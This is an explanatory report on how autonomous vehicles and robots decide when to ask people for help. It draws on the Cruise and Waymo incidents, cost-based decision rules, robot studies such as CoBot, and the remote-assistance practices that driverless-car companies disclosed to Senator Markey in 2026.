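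The detector is still informative. An alarm raises the chance of trouble from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 22, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 1 in 20,000. A 1 in 22 chance of serious trouble may well justify slowing down, which delays the vehicle by a few seconds. Calling a person is harder to justify, because helpers would spend a lot of time answering about 20 unnecessary calls for each useful one.

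Requiring two such detectors to agree before the car acts can remove many of the false alarms. If the detectors' mistakes are unrelated, false alarms fall to 0.4 per 1,000 decisions and about 69% of the remaining alarms are real, but the pair misses almost 10% of the trouble instead of 5%. The improvement may be much smaller if the same glare on the lens confuses both detectors.

The vehicle can also use what it knows about its situation to interpret an alarm. If 1 decision in 20 went wrong near roadworks, the original detector's alarms there would be right 71% of the time. A car that can recognise roadworks could therefore reasonably call for help after an alarm there, even if it would only slow down after the same alarm on an empty street.

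### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who ended up in the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath it. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, investigated the technical causes. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the events from the redacted version of Exponent's report:

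| Seconds from impact | What the taxi's software did | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| −4.8 | Predicted paths for the other car and the pedestrian that could meet, but did not consider a collision between them | The pedestrian was crossing in front of the other car |
| −2.0 | Lost continuous track of the pedestrian | The other car had hit her about a second earlier |
| 0 | Classified the impact as a side collision | The taxi had hit her with its front bumper at about 30 km/h |
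| 1.83 | Began to pull over, a twentieth of a second after stopping | She was under the taxi |
| 5.8 | Entered a degraded mode because a wheel was slipping | Her legs were obstructing the wheel |
| 8.8 | Came to a final stop | The taxi had dragged her about 6 m |

Misclassifying the crash as a side collision mattered because the taxi's response depended on the type of collision. According to the recall filing that Cruise submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the taxis would either stay where they were or pull over after a collision, depending on factors such as the location and apparent severity of the impact. The software was therefore assessing whether the taxi was fit to move, and its assessment was wrong.

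The taxi was also wrong about its position on the road, so it was lost for the task of pulling over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's finding that the taxi had failed to identify that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. It set off to reach the side of the road, a decision Koopman attributes partly to a mapping error.

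Exponent identified no failed hardware or software, so a search for a broken sensor would have found nothing to exclude. The taxi's body blocked most of the lidar's view of the pedestrian. Her feet and lower legs were in a side camera's view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them.

A vehicle that knows where its sensors can't see should account for those blind spots when it fails to detect a pedestrian. Suppose the software is 90% sure that somebody is close to the car. If its sensors would detect that person 95% of the time, a scan that finds nobody should reduce the probability to about 31%. But if the person would probably be in a blind spot, the scan would find nobody either way, so the probability should stay at about 90%. Koopman describes a taxi that behaved as if it had forgotten a pedestrian.

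The check that did help simply detected that the wheel's movement no longer matched the taxi's. The software then entered its degraded mode and stopped the taxi, which could otherwise have continued for up to 30 m. The software never identified why the wheel was slipping, but this time its fixed response to the alarm was the right one.

The taxi sent a three-second video of the collision to Cruise's remote staff, who connected within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over by then. Koopman argues that the taxi should at least have needed their approval to move after losing track of somebody who had probably just been hit. To follow that rule, the software would only have had to detect that it could not account for the pedestrian, not diagnose the collision correctly.

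### Waymo's freeway ban of November 2026

Waymo's problems with roadworks continued in 2026 despite an attempt to fix them. In April and May, six of its cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove into freeway construction zones, and seven more near San Francisco drove between cones into closed lanes, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed this to the cars "failing to recognize the construction zone", giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

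Those two causes call for different remedies. If a car fails to recognise a construction zone, better calibration might have made it doubt its reading of the scene. If it recognises the zone but enters anyway to avoid another hazard, its perception may be correct and its confidence justified. The fault is then in how the planner ranks the dangers, which a confidence score for perception won't reveal.

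Waymo updated the software and began returning to freeways in July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, attributes these dates to a spokesperson for the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state.

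Officers use a rolling roadblock to clear debris or an accident ahead. One or more patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on so that nobody overtakes, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Video showed the Waymo car speeding past the waiting traffic, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), and several officers had to block its path with their cars. The car may have detected every vehicle around it correctly, but it failed to act on what their movements meant, which makes this a case of being lost in the scene.

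On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from running driverless cars on any California freeway. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones. The DMV will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other such situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo also suspended its freeway rides in other states.

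Waymo then filed two recalls on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that one concerned closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo was still developing a remedy. The other concerned people directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had completed an update for it on 6 November. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the 8 May crash behind the second recall. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from view, and the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. The software seems to have failed in much the same way as Cruise's, by no longer acting on something important once it was out of sight. With its view blocked, the car could not have detected whether the officer was still signalling it to stop.

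The closed-lane filing covered eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, so there was roughly one incident per 260,000 rides, although the rate per freeway ride must be higher. A detector that checked each ride once, with a false-alarm rate of 2%, would raise about 5,200 false alarms per incident.

Groveman's published statements and Waymo's description of the earlier defect don't establish whether any of the cars asked for remote assistance. The Highway Patrol said it had no communication with Waymo about the roadblock, but a car could still have sent a request to Waymo's own staff. Driving into a closure at speed suggests that the car had no serious uncertainty, or that its uncertainty was never passed to the planner. But if a car did ask for help, its self-assessment may have worked, and the failure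 may have been in the answer or in what the car did while it waited.

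## When is asking a person worth the cost?

A vehicle can decide when to ask for help by comparing the expected harm from a mistake with the burden of interrupting a person. If it asks at the slightest uncertainty, it takes up nearly as much human time as a vehicle with a driver, but if it never asks, it makes mistakes that a person could have prevented.

### The expected-cost rule

The comparison needs four quantities:

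- p, the chance that the vehicle's own choice is wrong
- q, the chance that the choice is still wrong after advice
- L, the loss from a wrong choice
- c, the cost of asking, including the delay

If the vehicle acts alone, its average loss is pL. If it asks, it always pays c and still loses qL on average, because advice is sometimes wrong. Asking is better when c + qL is less than pL, which is the same as

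(p − q)L > c

Suppose a car has a 10% chance of choosing wrongly at a junction, advice would cut that to 2%, and a wrong choice costs 500. The advice is then worth (0.10 − 0.02) × 500 = 40. The car should ask if a call costs 10, but not if it costs 60. Both costs can be in seconds or dollars, as long as they use the same unit.

The car can also stop. If stopping costs 30, the three options compare like this:

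| Option | Expected cost | If a call costs 10 | If a call costs 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act alone | pL | 50 | 50 |
| Ask, then act | c + qL | 20 | 70 |
| Stop | fixed here at 30 | 30 | 30 |

The car should ask for help when a call costs little and stop when it costs a lot. But the cost of stopping depends heavily on where the car is. In a car park, it may be only a few minutes' delay. On a motorway, it includes the risk that another vehicle hits the car from behind, and a 2% chance of a crash that costs 5,000 would add 100 to the cost of stopping. If the car has to stand still while it waits for an answer, the cost of a call, c, includes that risk too.

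p is the probability that the vehicle will make the wrong choice, which can be low even when its position is uncertain. Suppose a car is equally likely to be on Hill Street or Mill Street, but its route goes straight on for the next 200 m in either case. p is zero over that stretch, so the car doesn't need an answer until the routes diverge. At the next junction, where one street requires a left turn and the other a right, p is 50%. If helpers name the right street 95% of the time, asking reduces the chance of a wrong turn from 50% to 5%, which is worth 0.45 × 500 = 225. The car can reduce c by asking early. At 36 km/h it takes 20 seconds to cover the 200 m, so an answer that arrives within that time causes no delay.

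The rule fails if the vehicle's estimate of p is too low. If the car in the first example puts p at 0.01 when it is really 0.10, it calculates the value of asking as (0.01 − 0.02) × 500 = −5. It won't ask even if calls are free, because it estimates that the helper is more likely to be wrong than the car. It won't stop either, because it expects a loss of 5 from acting alone, when the true expected loss is 50. A designer can't fix this by raising L, the loss assigned to a mistake, because that makes the value of asking more negative. The remedies are to calibrate p better or to always require the car to ask in certain situations, as in Koopman's proposal that the Cruise taxi should have needed approval before moving.

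The vehicle also needs an estimate of q, because people find some questions hard. *Asking for Help with the Right Question by Predicting Human Visual Performance* (2016) describes a robot that has to find a person in its camera images. A neural network, trained on answers from people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, predicts how likely people are to succeed with a given image. The robot then chooses between relying on itself, asking for help and moving to get more sensor data, within a limited energy budget. If an image is so dark that people would fail 9% of the time and the robot 10% of the time, asking is worth only 5 when L is 500, and moving for a better view may be worth more.

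### Eight questions or sixty-two

*An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010) describes CoBot, a robot that escorts visitors to meetings at Carnegie Mellon University. CoBot knows the building's layout but is sometimes unsure where it is. When it needs help, it asks the visitor, who doesn't know the building but can read a door label, to click on the robot's current location on a map.

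CoBot estimates its position from WiFi signals with a particle filter. Before each movement, it can check the largest group of particles for two signs of trouble. The particles may be too spread out, with a standard deviation above 2 m, or they may imply different next actions, such as turning and going straight on.

After the visitor answers, the software discards its old particles and scatters new ones around the place the visitor clicked. Scattering them allows for a click slightly off the true position, so the software treats the answer much like a noisy sensor reading.

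The researchers ran the robot through a schedule of 12 meetings on one floor, a route of 818 m, with five rules for when to ask:

| When CoBot asked | Questions | Time spent on questions | Driving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 s | 1,666 s |
| Wide spread and conflict | 8 | 64 s | 1,547 s |
| Wide spread | 25 | 200 s | 1,523 s |
| Conflict | 38 | 304 s | 1,495 s |
| Either | 62 | 496 s | 1,511 s |

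CoBot drove more directly when it asked questions, because it overshot fewer meeting rooms and junctions. Each question took 8 seconds, so these results give a rough test of the cost rule. The eight questions asked under the strictest rule saved 119 seconds of driving, or about 15 seconds each, which is more than the time they took. With 62 questions, the robot saved 155 seconds, so the additional 54 questions took 432 seconds and saved only 36.

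CoBot's total time, including stops to recalculate its position, was 1,692 seconds without help, 1,653 seconds with eight questions and 2,015 seconds with 62. Eight questions saved only about 2%, and Rosenthal and colleagues don't report how much the time varied between runs, so the saving may be partly luck. Luck is much less likely to explain why CoBot took five minutes longer with 62 questions than without help.

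The strictest rule reduced questions mainly in corridors, where the robot should keep going regardless of its exact position. When CoBot asked because of a wide spread alone, 16 of its 25 questions came in corridors. Under the strictest rule, it asked none there and only eight overall, four at intersections and four near meeting rooms, where a wrong position estimate could lead to a wrong action.

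CoBot asked for help when its confidence fell below a fixed threshold. It didn't calculate the burden of each question, although the paper includes a way to assign penalties to outcomes such as interrupting the visitor or arriving late. A trial with five real visitors showed why those penalties might need to differ between people. CoBot asked each visitor nearly the same number of questions on the way to four meetings. Four thought it asked too many, and one thought the number was about right. Four said they would use CoBot again, and the fifth said he would if it asked less often.

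A robot also needs fewer answers as its own abilities improve. *Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building* (Veloso, Biswas and colleagues, 2012) describes a later robot, CoBot-2, which drove more than 8.7 km in two weeks. It used a laser range-finder and a depth camera to work out its position on a floor without human help. It had no arms, so it still asked people to load objects and press lift buttons.

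CoBot-2 kept c low by asking people for whom helping was little extra work. Someone waiting for a lift will press the button anyway, and someone who has ordered a delivery wants it to succeed. When choosing a route, the software added a penalty to the travel time for disturbing people whose offices the robot would pass, and it could favour corridors where people enjoyed watching the robot go by.

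The robot could also recover from some bad answers. If a passenger told it to get out on the wrong floor, it would detect the mistake after leaving the lift, plan a new route and ask for help to get back in. A wrong answer of this kind has a small L, so the robot can tolerate a fairly high q.

### A person on call

RoboSAM, a factory robot from the University of Maryland, faces a different kind of uncertainty, which is whether it can pick a particular part out of a bin of jumbled parts and deliver it in a set position. *Robot can assess its situation and call a human for help* (Copeland, 2015) reports that the robot estimates its chance of success before it starts. If it is unsure, perhaps because the part is buried under others, it sends pictures to a person elsewhere, who might suggest stirring the bin and looking again.

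Satyandra Gupta, the robot's designer, justifies asking for help by its cost in Robohub's *SMEs need robots that know their limitations and ask for help* (2015). A robot that reaches for a part that has shifted may knock it further away, jam the machinery and shut down the whole production line. Gupta argues that helping the robot before such a failure usually costs far less than recovering afterwards. He also distinguishes a "human on call", who responds when the robot asks, from a person who must watch it and step in when it is about to make a mistake. One person on call can help several robots.

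Gupta's accounts don't describe the robot calculating these costs itself. In *Enhancing Robotic Unstructured Bin-Picking Performance by Enabling Remote Human Interventions*, Kaipa, Kankanhalli-Nagendra and colleagues (2016), from the same group, describe software that measures its confidence that it has recognised a part and the part's orientation, then decides whether to proceed or call a person.

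A threshold on confidence can give the same decisions as the cost rule. Rearranged, the rule is to ask when

p > q + c/L

With q at 0.02, c at 10 and L at 500, the vehicle should ask when its chance of being wrong exceeds 4%. This threshold works as long as q, c and L stay roughly constant, which is plausible for a robot that picks parts from one bin all day.

Assuming the same loss for every wrong choice is much less plausible for a car. The threshold for asking rises to 22% if a wrong choice means a short detour with a loss of 50, and falls to just above 2% if it could cause a crash with a loss of 50,000. A car with a single threshold of 4% would ask about many harmless detours and take some serious risks without asking.

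A vehicle can use the same calculation to decide what to do after an alarm. In the earlier example of a detector that catches 95% of trouble, only about 4.5% of the alarms were real. With L at 500 and q at 0.02, asking after such an alarm is still worth about 13, just enough to justify a call that costs 10.

### Including the person in the plan

So far, the vehicle has compared its options at one moment. A planner can also account for the need for help much earlier, for instance by choosing a longer route with fewer places where the vehicle will have to ask.

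*Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) defines a semi-autonomous system as one that can operate alone under some conditions but may need human intervention to reach its goals. A person may be able to see or infer something the machine can't, take an action it can't, or do the same action better.

Zilberstein distinguishes two types of system. In a type I system, the planner's model of the world contains no human helpers. A Roomba vacuum cleaner might benefit if its owner carried it upstairs, but its plan may have no way to represent this. He puts the Mars rover Curiosity in the same group, because it enters a safe mode when it detects certain irregularities and waits for engineers to construct a new plan. In a type II system, the planner's model includes what people can do and how uncertain their help is. A type II vacuum cleaner could plan from the start to text its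 owner and ask to be carried upstairs.

Only a type II system can use the cost rule in its planning, because a type I system has no p, q or c for future requests. A type I system can still stop safely, as Curiosity does, if its designers have built in a suitable response.

A vehicle can wait for help only in a state from which help can still succeed, which Zilberstein calls a live state. A dead end is a state from which the system can't reach its goal even with human help, such as a rover with a flat battery that it can no longer charge. He calls a type II system strong if it always stays in a safe state under stated assumptions about how people behave, and weak otherwise. Realistic assumptions include delays and human errors, so a strong system may need to override an instruction that leads to a dead end.

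Zilberstein's proposed planner prioritises keeping the system in a live state and only then minimises the cost of reaching the goal. The expected-cost rule, by contrast, allows a small chance of a dead end in return for a large enough saving. Suppose losing a rover has a cost of 1,000,000 and a shortcut has a one-in-a-million chance of a dead end. The expected cost of that risk is 1, so under the rule the rover would take the shortcut to save a minute worth 2. Zilberstein's planner would reject the shortcut if a route existed with no such risk.

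The strict priority is useful when the estimated danger is unreliable, because a rover that has underestimated it can't ask anyone to undo the result. But it is hard to apply on roads, where every manoeuvre has some chance of ending badly, so the planner would need a rule for which small risks to count as zero.

### Learning how much help to ask for

The designer of a new vehicle rarely knows p for every situation it will meet. A vehicle that starts out cautious can learn from the help it receives, because each approval or correction is evidence about its ability.

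Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, let a machine choose a level of autonomy along with each action. Their main example has four levels:

| Level | What the person does |
|---|---|
| No autonomy | Performs the action manually |
| Verified | Approves or rejects the action before the machine tries it |
| Supervised | Watches the machine act and can override it |
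| Unsupervised | Nothing |

The planner combines three models. The first describes the surroundings and the cost of each action, the second records which levels the machine may use for each action in each state, and the third predicts how the person will respond and what each kind of help costs. The planner then looks for the way to reach the goal with the lowest total cost, including the cost of help.

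At the verified level, for example, the machine predicts that it will make progress only if the person approves the action and the action works. If the person rejects it, the machine stays where it is and has still used some of the person's time. At the supervised level, the machine predicts that either the action will go ahead or the person will take over. These predictions improve as the machine collects responses.

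Basich and colleagues define a machine's competence as the level of autonomy that would have the lowest cost if the machine could predict the person's responses perfectly. This isn't always the highest level permitted. If a supervisor had to take over in nine of ten attempts at a difficult crossing, it might cost less to ask for approval first, or to let the supervisor handle the crossing from the start.

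Learning by trying new levels of autonomy would be dangerous if a car could experiment with driving unsupervised. The researchers therefore use "gated exploration", in which the car must get a person's permission before trying a level that its current limits forbid. It is more likely to propose levels that its model predicts will have a low cost.

In one simulation, a delivery robot repeatedly made the same trip across a campus. It had to cross roads and open doors, some of which it could handle and some of which it couldn't. The share of its actions at each level changed with experience:

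| Level | Start | Trip 25 | Trip 100 | Trip 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Verified | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Supervised | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsupervised | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

The robot's reliance on people rose, then fell. At the start, people were approving, supervising or performing 58.3% of its actions, and by trip 25 this had risen to 87.5%. By trip 150, the robot no longer asked for approval, but a person still performed one action in eight. In this simulation, handing over the actions the robot couldn't do was more efficient than having it request approval for them.

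The robot needed about 275 responses to learn this, most of them early on. All of them came from help it was receiving anyway, so nobody had to do extra work to train it. When the trips varied, it needed about 375 responses and roughly 450 trips to choose the best level almost everywhere on the campus.

In another simulation, a car had to enter the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. Before it moved out, the initial limits allowed it to ask for approval or hand over control. Once it was in the oncoming lane, waiting for an answer was no longer safe, so a supervisor had to be ready to take over. After fewer than 60 responses, the car had learned to choose the best level of autonomy in almost 90% of states, and it eventually passed the obstacle without supervision.

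These results depend on simulated people who answered consistently. The proof that the machine will find its best level also assumes that the person's pattern of responses eventually stabilizes and that the machine keeps encountering each situation. Real people can be consistent for reasons that the machine's model leaves out. Basich and colleagues describe a robot that can push doors open but can't pull them. If its model doesn't distinguish the two kinds of door, a person who correctly approves one and rejects the other will seem to be answering at random. The robot may then end up asking more often than it needs to.

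A supervisor who trusts the system too much is a more serious problem, because the system learns what the person permits. If the person approves dangerous manoeuvres that happen to end well, the system will underestimate the risk of acting alone.

The model also assumes that the machine knows which state it is in. A car can learn from experience where it tends to fail, but it can use that knowledge only if it knows where it is. For example, a car that has learned to ask for help at a difficult junction on Hill Street won't ask if its software mistakenly places it on Mill Street, where it has learned to drive alone.

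### A person as the fallback for unknown problems

A vehicle can also ask for help less often if it learns or is given specific responses to common problems. In *Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery*, Svegliato, Wray and colleagues propose a controller that decides which of several planners should be in charge. This is metareasoning, or reasoning about how to reason. One planner handles normal driving, and the others, called exception handlers, each deal with one kind of problem, such as a parked car. The default handler asks a person for help when a problem doesn't fit any of the other handlers.

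The controller maintains a belief about what is happening, just as a position filter maintains one about where the vehicle is. It might assign 70% to a clear road, 20% to a parked car and 10% to a slow-moving lorry. After each stretch of driving or attempt to handle a problem, the active planner reports the result, such as whether an obstacle is still in the way or is moving, and the controller updates the probabilities. It can then continue, start a routine to handle the problem, hand over to a person, or wait and edge forward to gather more information.

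Dividing the work between a controller and separate handlers keeps the calculation manageable. With 30 intersections and three kinds of obstacle, each described by 40 states, a single planner would have to consider 30 × 40³ = 1.92 million combinations. The controller needs only a summary of each handler: where it is likely to leave the car, whether it is likely to solve the problem, what it costs and what it will report. The human helper is summarized the same way, with a high cost that favors trying an automatic handler when one is likely to work.

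The researchers simulated a route with 12 obstacles. Three were static, like a parked car, three stopped and started, like a refuse lorry, three moved unpredictably, and three were of a kind that only a person could handle:

| Handlers available | Transfers to the driver | Time driven autonomously | Route time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver only | 12 | 51.4% | 750.2 s |
| Driver and static obstacles | 9 | 60.3% | 700.0 s |
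| Also stop-and-start obstacles | 6 | 72.0% | 649.8 s |
| Also unpredictable obstacles | 3 | 84.3% | 599.5 s |

Without any handlers, the car would have collided or waited forever at all 12 obstacles. With only the driver to help, it finished the route but took the longest. Each time the car avoided handing control to the driver, it saved about 17 seconds. Svegliato and colleagues say a safe transfer to or from the driver takes 8 seconds, so handing control over and back accounts for nearly all of the saving.

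The gains largely follow from the test's design, because the route had three obstacles for each new handler. More usefully, the test showed that the car could add handlers and still ask for help with the remaining problems. The team also demonstrated the system on a real road with a parked car, a slow car and an unpredictable pedestrian, but published no measurements from that run.

Their guarantee that the car can finish its route covers obstacles it can detect and identify, which may not include a mistaken position. If the belief assigns no probability to a wrong map match, nothing prompts the controller to start a handler for it or call the driver. The designer could add "position unreliable" as an exception and use a failed innovation test as one of the reports that raise its probability.

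### Asking when more than one answer is plausible

All these methods need a vehicle's confidence to reflect how often it is right, but confidence scores are often badly calibrated. Conformal prediction doesn't need the scores to be accurate probabilities. It uses examples with known answers to estimate how low the right option's score tends to fall, then, in a new situation, keeps every option that scores at least that high.

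*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) applies this to robots that use a language model to choose their next action. The method produces a set of plausible actions, and the robot asks a person to choose if the set contains more than one. If it contains only one, the robot takes that action.

Suppose a car's software lists and scores possible actions in each of 99 recorded scenes, and engineers know which action was right in each scene. They sort the scores of the 99 right actions and use the tenth lowest, 0.15, as the cut-off.

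At a set of roadworks, the software now scores its options like this:

| Action | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the cones | 0.55 | Yes |
| Follow the worker's wave | 0.30 | Yes |
| Turn round | 0.10 | No |
| Pull over | 0.05 | No |

Two actions remain, so the car asks a person which is right. If waiting had scored 0.90 and following the wave 0.06, only one would have remained and the car would have waited without asking.

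The guarantee comes from counting. If the new scene arises in the same way as the 99 recorded ones, the score of its right action is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 are in order. The cut-off excludes the right action only if its score is in one of the lowest ten places, which has a chance of 10%. In general, if ε is the error rate that the designer will tolerate and there are n recorded scenes, the cut-off is the kth lowest score, where k is ε(n + 1) rounded down. Then

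P(right action is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε

This works even if the software is overconfident. If it often gives the right action a low score, the cut-off falls and more actions remain in each set. Poor scores therefore lead to more questions, but they don't push the error rate above the limit the designer set.

The guarantee holds only if the software includes the right action among its options and the person chooses it when asked. If the person answers wrongly in another 2% of scenes, the overall success rate could be as low as 88%. The new scenes also have to resemble the recorded ones statistically, so a cut-off from one city may fail in another, or after a change in how crews mark roadworks.

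Even when these conditions hold, the 90% is an average. With 99 recorded scenes, the actual rate typically varies by about 3 percentage points, depending on which scenes the engineers recorded. The average also covers all kinds of scene. If roadworks make up 5% of scenes, the method could exclude the right action at every one of them and still meet the 90% target, as long as it did so in only about 5% of other scenes. A car that was lost but confident at every set of roadworks would then drive on without asking for help.

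A journey also contains many decisions, and if each has an independent 10% chance of error, a car gets five in a row right only 59% of the time. Engineers can set the cut-off for whole journeys rather than for single decisions, by recording the lowest score that the right action received at any step in each journey. This requires recordings of complete journeys and usually makes the car ask more often.

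Guaranteeing a very low error rate requires a lot of data. For ε = 0.001, the engineers need at least 999 recorded scenes. With fewer, k rounds down to zero, and the vehicle can keep the guarantee only by including every action and always asking for help. For one error in ten million, they would need almost ten million scenes.

The method also leaves open which ε to choose, because it takes no account of the cost of a question or a mistake. The cost rule can supply this. Suppose that with ε at 0.10 the car asks in 20% of scenes, and with ε at 0.02 it asks in 60%. If a question costs 10, a mistake costs 500 and the car makes as many mistakes as ε allows, the average cost per scene is

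ε = 0.10: 0.20 × 10 + 0.10 × 500 = 52

ε = 0.02: 0.60 × 10 + 0.02 × 500 = 16

The stricter setting is better until a question costs 100, at which point both settings cost 70. If a question costs more than 100, the car should ask less often and accept more mistakes, unless stopping costs less.

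## How do driverless vehicles on public roads ask for help?

On 3 February 2026, Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies that develop automated vehicles. Waymo, Zoox, Motional and Tesla work on driverless taxis, Aurora on driverless lorries, and May Mobility on vehicles for public transport and ride-hailing. Nuro supplies its driving software to other firms. The seven companies' replies describe, in varying detail, what happens between a vehicle's request for help and a person's answer.

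Outsiders have checked little of what the companies wrote about their own systems, but Waymo reports that TÜV SÜD, a certification body, audited its remote assistance in 2025 and found that it followed the AVSC's guidance.

### One request from start to finish

Motional's letter gives the most detailed example. A car reaches a pick-up area with unfamiliar traffic controls, recognises that the situation is unusual, and stops. It sends a request for help to a centre in Las Vegas, with information about the scene and a proposed plan. An agent there can approve the plan or suggest another, such as changing lanes twice in a row to get past a blockage instead of waiting for it to clear. The car checks its surroundings again just before it moves, and stays where it is if it detects something in its path.

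The companies set different thresholds for asking. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives an unusual road closure as an example of when a lorry might ask for a human's judgement. Waymo's cars ask whenever more context might help, even if the software could confidently proceed. May Mobility's staff approve or suggest choices that would take a vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. This seems closer to a fixed rule than a confidence threshold, so it could still work when the vehicle is overconfident. At Tesla, passengers can also ask for help.

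In all these examples, the vehicle has trouble understanding the scene around it. None of the seven companies mentions a vehicle asking for help because it is unsure of its position, although their systems may well allow for it.

The request then has to reach a suitable person. Waymo's software assigns it to an available agent certified for that type of request. Waymo's agents return to a shared pool after answering and don't watch particular cars for trouble. Tesla's operators also work from a queue and can connect to a car only when the software assigns them to it. Zoox's staff monitor the fleet but give guidance only when a car requests it.

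Zoox's remote helpers can see and hear what the car's sensors detect. They can also see the car's planned next move, which shows them what the software may have misinterpreted. Motional's agents get data from the car's outside cameras and sensors, but they can't see or hear inside the cabin.

Waymo's agents may only have to confirm whether anyone is in the car or whether it is clean, but for harder requests they can suggest a path around an obstacle. The table compares what each company allows. Some of the delay figures come from follow-up answers that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

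| Company | What the remote person can do | Remote driving | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Give information or suggest a path | No, apart from a 2 mph tool described below | Median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms overseas |
| Aurora | Give information or advice | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest a driving choice | No | Usually 100 to 140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | No | At worst 333 ms |
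| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | No | 200 ms |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | No | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back to it |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the route, or nudge the car a short distance | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Not given |

### What the vehicle does while it waits

Motional's cars are usually stationary or moving very slowly during a request for help. Waymo's cars keep making their own driving decisions, and Waymo says in its letter that in the "vast majority" of cases the car resolves the question before anyone answers. For instance, the car may have moved far enough to see past a parked van, or the van may have driven off.

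Frequent early requests therefore burden Waymo less than their number suggests. A request that the car withdraws causes no wait and takes perhaps a few seconds of an agent's attention, so under the expected-cost rule it can be worth making even when the car's uncertainty is low.

If nobody answers an Aurora lorry's request for help, it is supposed to carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo, Zoox, Motional and Nuro say their vehicles respond similarly to a lost connection.

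Waymo's cars also alert staff to a suspected collision within about 100 milliseconds. But Waymo designs them to pull over whether or not a person confirms the collision. Waymo mentions no exception in its letter for cases like the Cruise accident, in which Koopman wanted a person to approve the move first.

### How the vehicle checks the answer

All the companies whose remote assistants only give advice say that the automated driving system stays in control and can refuse a suggestion. In a video Waymo cites, a remote assistant suggests a path, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to cross it. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to make room, the assistant proposes that it rejoin the road, and it does. May Mobility's system can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion.

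This check is good at catching outdated advice. The assistant's picture is always slightly old, while the car's sensors show what is there now. If a cyclist has appeared since the assistant looked, the car can detect the cyclist and wait.

The check is much weaker when the assistant has misread the scene. Suppose a car can't tell whether a row of cones closes its lane, and the assistant wrongly answers that the lane is open. The car can confirm that nothing solid is in the way, but it can't confirm that it may legally drive there, because that is the question it needed help to answer. Markey's office makes a similar objection, citing a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information.

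A car's software can guard against some wrong answers by treating them as evidence instead of instructions. If the software assigns a 90% probability to the lane being closed, and assistants are right 95% of the time, the answer "open" should lower that probability to about 32%, which is still high enough to justify asking a second person. It is unclear from the letters whether any company's software combines its own confidence with the answer this way.

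### Where advice ends and driving begins

Tesla is the only one of the seven that lets remote staff drive. Tesla's letter describes this as a last resort for moving a car that is stuck in a bad place without waiting for someone to reach it. An operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, though another passage in the letter requires the car to be stationary. The car then limits the operator to 10 mph (16 km/h), limits acceleration, and accepts commands only after checking its own condition and the quality of the connection.

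Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a similar tool. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained employee in the US can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

In such a case, the person chooses when the car moves and roughly where it goes, and the car's software carries out the movement. Under the definitions used earlier, this is assistance rather than driving only if the person isn't responsible for noticing a pedestrian who steps in front of the car. The automated driving system must be able to detect the pedestrian and stop without the person's help.

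### Why delay matters less for advice

Video takes time to reach a remote driver, and the command to brake takes time to get back to the car. If each takes 250 milliseconds, the car travels for half a second after a hazard appears before it receives the command, even if the driver reacts instantly. At 50 km/h it travels 7 m in that time, and at Tesla's limit of 10 mph it travels 2.2 m. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no research or federal standard that sets a comparable limit for advice.

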